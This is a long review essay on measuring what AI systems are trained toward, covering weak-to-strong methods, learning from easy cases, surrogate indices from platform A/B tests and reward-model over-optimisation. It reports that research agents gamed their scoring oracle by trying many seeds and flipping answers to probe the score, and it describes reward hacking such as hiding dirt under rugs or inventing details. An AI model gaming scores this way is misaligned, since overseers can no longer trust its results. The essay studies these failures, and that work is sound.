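*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reported by far the largest gain on preferences, achieved by giving the problem to AI agents. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

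The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, accuracy improved by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they did not draw out the model's preferences well enough for the method to work.

The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and learn each time how much of the gap they had recovered. A developer may lack this help, because calculating that figure requires correct labels. Some agents abused it by retraining with many random seeds and keeping the highest-scoring result, or by flipping a single answer to see whether the score went up. A developer of cleaning robots could run a similar search by setting aside a few hundred long inspections to score the candidate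 methods, preferably with a second set that the agents never see. This would not be possible for work that no human can judge, because there would be no correct labels.

### Learning from easier cases

A developer can also collect careful judgements of easy cases and hope that the model extends them to hard ones. An empty meeting room might take ten minutes to inspect properly, while a crowded storeroom might take an afternoon. Labels for meeting rooms would be accurate and quick to collect, but the training data would include no labels for storerooms.

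Early results were very good. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained or prompted language models with easy questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge, then tested them on hard ones. Easy questions usually produced 70% to 100% of the improvement over an untrained model that hard questions did. If hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, the easy ones were more often than not the better purchase. In one test, easy questions also gave better results than hard ones when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

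The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On university science questions, prompting with examples for 13- to 14-year-olds gave 74% of the improvement, and examples for eight- to nine-year-olds gave 57%. Hase and colleagues think a few easy examples prompt the model to give correct answers it can often already produce, rather than teaching it new skills. They acknowledge that the model may have seen some of the test questions before.

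Kordi and colleagues challenged these results. They estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing. In this formula, a model of ability *a* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. They sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped mostly at neighbouring levels. The benefit faded at more distant levels, where models sometimes did worse than with no training.

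These findings conflict less than they appear to. Kordi and colleagues argue that earlier studies overestimated the effect because questions that are hard for people may be easy for models. But a developer deciding which labels to buy cares about what people find hard, because that determines how much the labels cost. The training method may also matter. Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small problems and tested them on larger ones, and every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on harder problems. Reinforcement learning did best, though accuracy still fell as the problems got harder.

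The most troubling results concern models that learn a more obvious quality than the intended one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) again used PolitiFact claims, asking the language model Llama 3.1 8B which were factually correct. Their methods had either no labels or labels only for a much easier task. Nearly every method sorted the claims more by political leaning than by accuracy. In another test, the methods were about as confident about political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as about arithmetic. This undermines one hope behind the 2018 project, that a model would recognise the cases it couldn't judge and pass them to a person.

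The test was severe because the easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, is very different from checking a politician's claim, and the model had to answer without reasoning first. Learning from easy cases also had one clear success, in telling harmful computer commands from safe ones. A larger model trained only on the number comparisons ranked a safe sequence above a harmful one 87% of the time. No other method got above 75% when at least 99% of its training examples were safe. That matters for the robot, since most rooms will contain no hidden mess. However, Canavan and colleagues warn that a developer without accurate labels for the real task might not notice a failure until it had done serious damage.

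### When training on a proxy carries over

All these approaches train a system on one task in the hope that it will do well on another. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls the easier one the training proxy and the intended one the true task. For the robot, the proxy might be leaving no visible dirt, and the true task is leaving an office that satisfies the user after hours of inspection. The paper gives three conditions for success:

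1. Doing well on the proxy reliably indicates doing well on the true task.
2. This remains so when conditions change between training and use.
3. The system's performance also survives the change in conditions.

The robot example only partly meets the requirement of a reliable link, because rooms with no visible dirt can still have a mess under the rug. But the developer can measure how often that happens. If long inspections of 200 randomly chosen rooms that look clean find a hidden mess in 30, the proxy is wrong about 15% of such rooms. The developer would have to repeat the inspections during training, since a robot rewarded for visible cleanliness may hide more dirt over time, a case of *over-optimisation*. Nobody can measure the link this way for the AI research that the paper is mainly about, because nobody can reliably judge the true task.

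The link between quick and slow judgements can also weaken when the robot moves to different offices. Suppose it trained in offices with bare floors, where a floor that looks clean usually is. In offices with rugs, it might sweep dirt under them. The floors would look just as good, so the quick score would stay high, and only long inspections in the new offices would reveal the problem.

A loss of skill is easier to spot. A robot that learned to sweep dry dust might smear the oil on a workshop floor, but the smears would be visible and the quick score would drop.

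The paper treats changes between training and use as less worrying than an initially weak link between quick and slow judgements, partly because developers can continue training on data from the new setting. That should work for the oily floor. For the rugs, it would work only if the new data included some long inspections, because otherwise the robot would keep earning reward for floors that only look clean.

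## Predicting long-run outcomes from the first days of use

Online platforms face the cleaning robot's problem on a large scale. A company that changes how it ranks videos wants to know whether people will still be using the service in six months, but it wants to decide within a week or two whether to keep the change. It runs an A/B test, which gives the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another, and uses the short-run difference between the groups to estimate the long-run difference. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 tests a year, and some run over 100,000. A few of these tests last long enough to show whether the early predictions were right.

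Predicting the effect of a change differs from predicting one person's considered opinion. People who use a service heavily in their first week tend to be heavy users six months later, so early use is a good predictor of who will stay. But a change that increases first-week use won't necessarily make more people stay. A developer choosing between two policies needs to know the effect of switching, and a model can predict individual outcomes well while getting that effect wrong.

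### How a surrogate index works

The standard method comes from economics. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two sets of data. Old records contain people's short-run behaviour and their long-run outcomes, but need not include any experiment. The new experiment shows which version each person got and how they behaved at first, but their long-run outcomes haven't happened yet. The method has three steps:

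1. In the old records, fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome from the short-run measures and each person's background. Its prediction is the *surrogate index*.
2. Apply the model to everyone in the new experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction for people with the old version from the average for people with the new one.

Let *Y* be the long-run outcome, *S* the short-run measures and *X* the person's background. *W* is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old, and *P* is O for the old records and E for the experiment. The index is then

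μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* given *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*, *P* = O].

In a randomised experiment with a linear model, the estimated effect is γ × (*S̄*₁ − *S̄*₀), where γ is the weight the model gives to the short-run measure, and *S̄*₁ and *S̄*₀ are its averages under the new and old versions. With several measures, their contributions are added. Suppose each extra point in mathematics has been associated with a rise of 0.4 percentage points in the share of pupils who finish school, and each extra point in reading with a rise of 0.2. If smaller classes add five points in mathematics and three in reading, the index predicts a rise of 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6 percentage points.

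The answer is correct on average under three assumptions. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are the outcomes a person would have with the new and old versions.

| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Among people with the same background, who gets the new version has nothing to do with how they would respond to either | *W* ⊥ (*Y*(0), *Y*(1), *S*(0), *S*(1)) given *X*, in E |
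| Surrogacy | Once we know a person's background and short-run behaviour, knowing which version they got tells us nothing more about their long-run outcome | *W* ⊥ *Y* given *S* and *X*, in E |
| Comparability | The same background and short-run behaviour lead to the same long-run outcomes in both sets of data | *P* ⊥ *Y* given *S* and *X* |

Random assignment guarantees the first assumption. The other two are harder to defend, because neither dataset records both the version a person got and their long-run outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that no analysis of the two datasets can show these assumptions are false, even if they are.

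### Clicks that predict the wrong thing

Suppose in the old records, each extra click in the first week was associated with an extra half day of later use. A new headline style adds two clicks per person, so the index predicts a gain of 2 × 0.5 = 1 day. But the new headlines are clickbait, and the resulting loss of trust reduces later use by 1.5 days, so the true effect is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 days.

Surrogacy fails here because a person who clicked ten times on misleading headlines will use the service less than someone who clicked ten times on honest ones. Comparability also fails if the old records date from when the headlines were honest. Statisticians call this a *surrogate paradox*, in which a change improves a short-run measure that normally goes with better outcomes but makes the outcome worse.

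Athey and colleagues give a similar example, a clickbait advertisement, and suggest adding the time people spend on the advertiser's website to the index. People who click by mistake tend to leave quickly, so the two measures together would usually be less biased than clicks alone. For the cleaning robot, it might help to weigh the dirt in its bin as well as glance at the floor, since dirt swept under a rug never reaches the bin.

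The paradox can arise without deception. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives the example of a streaming service, where people with more free time both watch more and are more likely to keep subscribing. The old records therefore make an extra hour of viewing appear to increase retention more than it does, and the index overestimates the benefit of any change that adds hours.

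A change can also affect different people in opposite ways. Suppose 900 of a company's 1,000 subscribers would never cancel and the other 100 are wavering. After a redesign, the loyal subscribers each watch an hour more per week, while the wavering ones each watch half an hour less and ten of them cancel. Average viewing rises by 51 minutes a week even though the company loses subscribers.

Even a detailed record of the first week can't capture every effect of a permanent change. A chatbot that flatters its users will still be flattering them in the fifth month, and the effect of that later flattery doesn't pass through anything they did in the first week. Hung and Chen (2026) note in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* that when a change affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the short-run measures, we can't estimate the size of that effect from the two datasets.

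### A check against nine years of data

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial followed 5,445 people in Riverside County for nine years, over which the programme raised the share in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-run results and tried to predict them, using data on 13,725 people from three other counties as the old records.

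| Quarters of Riverside data used | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, which had a large effect that later faded. Anyone who assumed the early effect would last would have overestimated the benefit for years. With six quarters of data, the index came close to the true effect because the other counties' records showed how much early employment was worth later. With only one quarter, it was further off than the simple average.

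Because they had the full results, the researchers could also test the assumptions. With six quarters of data, they found no sign that surrogacy failed for employment. Comparability did fail, by about one percentage point, which was too small to spoil the estimate. But a researcher in the second year of the trial would not have known the failure was that small. Without assuming comparability, the same six quarters of data were consistent with anything from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4.

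### Netflix's 200 tests

The job programme is only one success for the method. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked it on 200 experiments at Netflix. The experiments compared personalisation algorithms and had 1,098 arms in total, each a group of users who got one new version. The researchers predicted each arm's average effect over 63 days from data on the first 14 days. Their index used only earlier values of the outcome itself. To predict an effect on daily viewing, for example, it would use only daily viewing in those 14 days. The researchers then checked whether a team relying on the index would have made the same decisions as a team that waited for the full 63 days.

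The two approaches reached the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right for the roughly 79% of arms that showed none over 63 days. Some agreement is also automatic, because the 63 days include the first 14. The 95% also looks slightly too high, because the index found no significant effect in 86.5% of arms, so the two approaches must have disagreed on at least 7.5%.

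The decisions to launch are more informative. Suppose a team launches any version with a significant positive effect. For every 100 versions that pass this test on the 63-day measure, a team using the index would launch 65 (a *recall* of 65%). It would also launch about 17 that showed no clear benefit after 63 days, so 79% of its launches would pass on the 63-day measure (its *precision*). It would not have launched any version that was significantly harmful over that time.

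The main drawback is therefore missed improvements, which Netflix could make up for by testing more ideas. It would need about 53% more tests to find as many good versions as before, and shortening tests from two months to two weeks could make room for up to four times as many tests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that faster testing is probably worth the missed improvements, provided that extra tests cost little and the additional ideas are as good as the earlier ones.

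An AI developer could accept the same trade-off if failing to reward some good behaviour only slowed training. Rewarding harmful behaviour would be worse, and the Netflix result is reassuring about that risk only if the harm appears within 63 days.

### Where early results reverse

Sigerson and colleagues report the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that changes rarely look good at first and turn out bad, or the reverse. Microsoft researchers had looked for experiments in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other, and found none. Participants said reversals are more common in content quality and relevance, in games that push players hard to spend money, and in some pricing tests.

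Most of the published examples concern quality or relevance.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from a random group's rankings | After one month, most measures of activity were higher; people saw about 0.4% more items | After two years, activity was lower |
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the comparison group |
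| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was above the comparison group's |
| Bing made its search results less relevant on purpose | People put more effort into refining their searches | People came back less often |

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), the report of an earlier workshop, suggests why quality is a weak spot. Many participants had found that lower-quality items attracted more engagement (clicks, comments, shares and the like). The report also cites Mark Zuckerberg's observation that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like them. Their *fast judgement* of such a post differs from their *slow judgement*.

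This matters for AI systems because a chatbot's replies are its content, so most changes to how it replies affect the quality of that content. Sigerson and colleagues remark that chatbots may have the same prediction problem as platforms, with changes to the language model or its standing instructions in place of changes to a ranking algorithm. Companies such as OpenAI already run A/B tests on chatbots. But if reversals occur mainly when content quality changes, their rarity across all product changes is weak evidence of how often they would occur in a chatbot.

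The claim that reversals are rare also rests on incomplete evidence. The participants suspected that published work exaggerates their frequency, because a reversal makes a better story. But companies usually stop a test early if the change looks very bad, and save their longest tests for their most important changes, so nobody has a representative sample. Effects often change in size without changing sign. A badging feature at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. The effects of extra advertisements on the music service Pandora could more than double between two months and a year.

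### Simple measures and past experiments

Netflix's index used earlier values of a single outcome. The workshop participants favoured an even simpler measure, the *autosurrogate*, which is the early effect on the outcome of interest, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. If a change raises daily use by 2% in the first week, the autosurrogate might predict a 2% rise over six months. Participants said this was hard to improve on. They also distrusted elaborate indices because product teams need to know why an index moved, which is hard to explain when a model has dozens of inputs.

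They mostly judged success by whether the early and late results led to the same decision, which is easier than getting the size of the effect right. Autosurrogates also work poorly for rare events such as travel bookings and for radical changes to a product. Some outcomes have no early version at all. A developer can ask people how satisfied they are on the first day and the thirtieth, but people can't report annoyance on the first day about problems they haven't found yet.

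When a long-run outcome has no obvious early version, a developer has to choose other measures to predict it. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) tested how well many kinds of behaviour predicted whether people would keep using a platform. Saving items and exploring a subject in depth were among the best predictors. Large amounts of shallow browsing were often misleading once the researchers controlled for how much content people had seen. People also returned sooner after longer sessions, but having more free time could explain both.

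Past experiments avoid the problem of free time. Random assignment gives both groups about the same amount, so free time can't explain why one group later uses the service more. A company with many completed long experiments can study how early effects turned into late ones. The participants preferred this approach to learning from ordinary records. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, methods based on ordinary records often misjudged the long-run effect of advertisements, and sometimes predicted the wrong direction.

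In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) tried this with 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. They predicted each change's effect on day 55 from its effects on days 6 to 19, by finding past experiments with a similar early pattern. This was more accurate than predicting outcomes for the treatment and control groups separately and subtracting. The effects also followed a different trend over time from the outcomes. The trends should have matched if surrogacy and comparability held and the relationships were linear. The researchers had only daily averages for each group, so they couldn't compare their method with a surrogate index built from individual users' data.

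Few companies have enough long experiments to do this well, and chance can mislead those that do. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both its early and its late results will look good. Across many experiments, the two will therefore appear linked even if none of the changes had any effect. Sigerson and colleagues describe several remedies. One is to split each experiment's users at random and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, so that the same chance imbalance can't influence both.

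### Predicting what people would say in a survey

The outcomes so far have been continued use, revenue and employment, none of which is the same as satisfaction. For example, people may return every day to an app they wish they used less. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking rarely shift overall satisfaction enough for a typical experiment to detect. Platforms have had more success asking people about single items, for instance whether a post was worth their time.

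Most people never see such a question, so platforms train a model to predict how they would have answered. YouTube predicts answers for all its viewers and uses them to rank videos. This kind of model closely resembles a chatbot's reward model. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop were already using item surveys.

Surveys have an advantage over likes because the platform can choose at random whom to ask, whereas a small, very active minority supplies most of the likes. However, models predict survey answers only weakly. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model accounts for roughly 4% of the variation (0.2² = 0.04). Such a weak prediction can still improve a ranking a little across millions of viewers, but it would be a poor guide to whether a particular person was satisfied. Several platforms also found that the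 same model did not work equally well for different subjects, such as cats and politics.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a recent system of this kind for short videos. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that people scrolling through Reels occasionally see the question "How well does this video match your interests?", with five possible answers. Because the answers are sparse, Meta adds a small model on top of its existing recommendation system rather than training a whole system on them. The existing system already predicts events such as likes, and the small model uses those predictions to help estimate the survey answer.

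Meta credits the system with gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction. Lakhani (2026) reports in *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement* that it identified what people wanted to see with 63.2% precision, up from 48.3% with the older signals. That is a substantial improvement, though it implies that more than a third of the videos the model picked were poor matches.

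Even if a platform surveys users at random, those who reply may not be a random sample. Suppose it surveys 500 heavy users and 500 light users, and 40% of the heavy users reply but only 10% of the light users do. If 80% of the heavy users who reply are satisfied, and 40% of the light users who reply are, then 180 of the 250 respondents are satisfied, or 72%. The platform can correct for the difference in reply rates by giving each light user's answer four times the weight, which lowers the estimate to 60%.

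Meta corrects for sampling and non-response, according to a summary by Endigest, but it still lists bias in how it samples and delivers surveys as something to improve. Weighting works only if the light users who reply resemble the light users who don't. Someone who closes the app in irritation never sees the next question, and giving calmer people more weight won't recover the missing answer. A chatbot developer who relies on ratings from willing users has the same problem.

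Timing is another limitation. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" and treats the answer as a measure of their immediate experience. The answer is more direct evidence of satisfaction than a click, but it is still a fast judgement. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) goes further by linking people's views of single items to whether they keep using the platform. Ranking with a model of those views increased retention in large A/B tests and reduced people's exposure to low-quality content. Learning whether people were glad they stayed would require a later survey.

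### From product changes to a trained policy

Nearly all this evidence comes from changes that people designed to improve a product, not to raise a prediction such as Netflix's 14-day one. Training an AI policy to maximise such a prediction means searching for whatever raises it, and strong optimisation tends to find the cases where the prediction is wrong.

One workshop participant described how this can happen even without AI. Past experiments might show that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team that wants to raise activity on day 7 could then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise for a reason unrelated to the earlier pattern. Participants generally agreed that an index works well only for experiments similar to those it came from, so an index based on notification experiments might be very misleading about rankings.

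The size of a change matters as well as its kind. Athey and colleagues show that when comparability fails, the bias depends partly on how strongly the change affects the short-run measures. Suppose each click corresponded to 0.5 days of later use in the old records but corresponds to only 0.3 now. The index then overestimates later use by only 0.02 days per person for a small product change that adds 0.1 clicks per person, but by two days for a policy that adds ten. Ten extra clicks may also be more than almost anyone made in the old records, in which case the model has little data on which to base its prediction.

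The best evidence on a policy trained against an index comes from *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), in which Yang, Eckles and colleagues studied which digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. In an experiment on about 45,000 subscribers, they cut the price for 806 of them from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. They predicted each subscriber's revenue over 18 months from payments and reading in the first six months, and trained a policy to offer the discount where it would raise predicted revenue. After the 18 months, they trained another policy on the actual revenue and compared the two.

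The policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers. The one trained on predictions earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with a confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more, so the experiment could not establish which policy earned more. A policy trained to raise revenue in the first few months did not do detectably better than giving nobody a discount. An index based on only the first month also produced no detectable gain, presumably because nobody had yet faced the return to full price.

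This shows that optimising against an index can work, but the policy only chose whether to offer a particular discount, and the experiment had already tested both options on similar people. A language model can produce replies unlike anything in the old data, including replies that please people for a week but later lose their trust. Yang and colleagues also kept some randomness in their second round of offers so that they could detect changes in subscribers' responses.

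A chatbot developer could do something similar by leaving a random group of users on an older model for several months. Sigerson and colleagues consider even a few long experiments very valuable for checking an index. But platforms often keep altering a product during a long test, so it is hard to tell which version caused the result. AI training would make this worse. If a developer releases a new policy every week and waits six months to learn how one turned out, that policy will be 26 versions old by then.

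## Why choosing the highest predicted score goes wrong

A quick score can be right on average across all the rooms a robot cleans and still be too high for the room that scores best. The top room usually scores highest partly because it is clean and partly because the score contains an error in its favour. Training a policy repeats this selection thousands of times, since it makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) quote in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

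### The best of a hundred

In the simplest case, the predicted score *U* is the true score *V* plus an error *X*. Suppose *V* and *X* are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero, so the predictor is accurate on average.

The developer takes 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest *U*. The variances of independent quantities add, so *U* has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, so the winner's predicted score averages 1.41 × 2.5, or about 3.5. The true score and the error contribute equally to the spread of *U*, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. The winner's true score therefore averages about 1.8, compared with 2.5 if the developer could see the true scores and choose the highest.

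If *V* and *X* are normal with a mean of zero but have different variances, the rule becomes

E[*V* given *U* = *u*] = *u* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*)).

| Candidates | Winner's predicted score | Winner's true score | Best true score available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Halving every predicted score would correct the forecast, but the same candidate would still rank first, so the developer would still get 1.8 rather than 2.5. Choosing the highest predicted score is still sensible here, because the chosen candidate's true score keeps rising as the developer searches more candidates, though only half as fast as its predicted score. The true score can stall or fall only if the errors behave differently.

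### When a few errors are enormous

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential decay as that value increases. Formally, e^(*tx*) × P(*X* > *x*) grows without limit as *x* increases, for every *t* above 0. Financial returns are a common example.

Suppose the true scores are still standard normal, but about one prediction error in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100. The highest predicted score among 100 candidates is then typically around 10, and that candidate's true score averages about 0.3. Among 10,000 candidates, the highest predicted score is typically above 100, and that candidate's true score averages about 0.03. The largest error grows with the number of candidates, and when it is around 100, a difference of a point or two in true score hardly affects which candidate is chosen.

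Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, assuming that the errors are independent of the true scores. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true scores, then as the developer raises the predicted score a candidate must reach, the average true score of those that pass falls back to the average for all candidates. If the errors have light enough tails instead, and true scores have no upper limit, the average true score of those that pass rises without limit.

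Even when errors have light tails, choosing the highest predicted score can fail if the size of the error depends on the true score. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, true scores are standard normal. The predictor is exactly right about candidates with true scores below −1 or above 1, but its error for the mediocre candidates in between is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every true score. Yet a predicted score above 6 comes from a mediocre candidate more than a million times as often as from an excellent one, because true scores above 6 are so rare. Kwa and colleagues put the average true score of the selected candidates at 0 in the limit. By my own calculation it should approach 1, the top of the mediocre range, but in either case making the threshold stricter does not lead to excellent work.

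### Errors in rarely visited states

The errors can also occur in situations that are rare in the training data. Suppose the robot vacuums nearly every room, but pours solvent on the floor in one room in 10,000. The reward model correctly gives vacuuming 0.8. It gives solvent 1.0 because the floor looks shiny, but the true reward is −10 because the solvent strips the varnish. The model's average error over the data is 11 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.001, so it looks very accurate. A test on 1,000 random rooms would probably include no solvent. But a policy trained to maximise the predicted reward would use solvent in every room and get a true reward of −10 each time.

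A predictor with low average error can therefore still produce a poor policy, because training changes which situations come up. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a related result that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved for learning from comparisons. For a simple class of rewards, the fitted reward converges on the right one as data accumulate, but a policy trained on it can still fail. A policy trained on a pessimistic version of the reward succeeds if the data cover enough of the relevant behaviour.

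Real reward models show the same weakness. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size on the same preferences, varying only the random seeds. The largest models were about 71% accurate on summaries like those in the training data, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Their disagreements grew after a policy was trained with reinforcement learning to score well on one of them.

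### The curves OpenAI measured in 2022

Measuring how far true quality falls behind the predicted score takes far more human judgements than most researchers can afford, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large reward model in place of people. This *gold* model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller *proxy* models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised replies against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

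They measured how far the policy had moved with *KL divergence*. If π₀(*y*) is the starting policy's probability of giving reply *y* and π(*y*) is the new policy's, then

KL = Σ π(*y*) × ln[π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)], summed over all possible replies.

KL is zero if the two policies are identical. If the starting policy chose between two replies with equal probability and the new one chooses the first 90% of the time, KL is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. Choosing the best of *n* replies gives a KL of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 3.6 nats for 100 replies.

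With *d* = √KL, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

- choosing the best of *n* replies: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Both curves rise and then fall, which is over-optimisation. The constant α determines the early gain, and β determines how quickly errors reduce it. For the best of *n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at *d* = 2.5, or about the best of 1,400 replies. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using up to 1,000 replies, then tested it successfully on 60,000.

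Independent normal errors can't produce a curve that falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to replies unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers in the data are always better, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could be optimised further before the gold score fell. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same KL.

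*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's replies to human-written ones.

### What newer experiments found

The gap between predicted and true scores remains with newer models, though true quality does not always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters against reward models of similar size, and used two larger reward models as the gold standard. They measured the share of the predicted gain that did not appear in the gold score, which is 1 − (gold gain ÷ predicted gain). In the best-of-100 example, this share would be 50%. After reinforcement learning, it was between 41%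 and 66%.

The gold score levelled off, falling by no more than 0.1 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty for this. Training the reward models on more data narrowed the gap. When they chose the best of 64 replies, the unsupported share of the gain was 42% with 5,000 training pairs, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

The average gold score didn't show some striking changes in the policies' behaviour. Wang and colleagues asked the policies ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. The reward model built on Qwen favoured confident details, while the one built on Llama favoured replies that seemed diligent, such as explanations of how to look something up.

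| Reward model used in training | Qwen policy: questions left unanswered | Qwen policy: details invented | Llama policy: questions left unanswered | Llama policy: details invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 83% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | 10% | 97% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | 67% | 17% | 98% | 30% |

Both reward models had the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, about 80%. No one could tell from that figure that one would produce a policy that makes things up and the other a policy that avoids answering.

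Training sometimes collapses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy kept apologising until the training run broke down.

A more accurate reward model can train a worse policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds of AI judge for short stories. One kind reasoned before choosing the better of two stories, and the other chose immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger gold judge on human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained by the quick judges reached a higher peak score from the same gold judge.

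A policy trained with one reasoning judge reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501 with further training. By then, a policy trained with the same model, but without any preparation as a judge, had reached 542. A reasoning judge saved partway through its training, when it was 79% accurate, also produced a better policy than the finished judge, which was 82% accurate.

The gold judge may have favoured the quick judges, since it too answered without reasoning. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the quick judge's policy in only 42. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a quick judge's best policy began with the same line, which suggests that a policy could get a high gold rating without writing varied stories. The evidence that held-out accuracy is a poor guide to training is stronger than the evidence that reasoning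 makes judges worse.

Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. The effect of policy size is less clear. Under a reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320. Gao and colleagues, however, had found that policy size made little difference to when the peak came.

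Aouad and colleagues studied how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and chose among up to 8,192 replies to each prompt. The largest achievable true gain grew roughly with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. In their theory, the gain grows with √min(ln *M*, *K*) when the policy's KL is limited to *K*.

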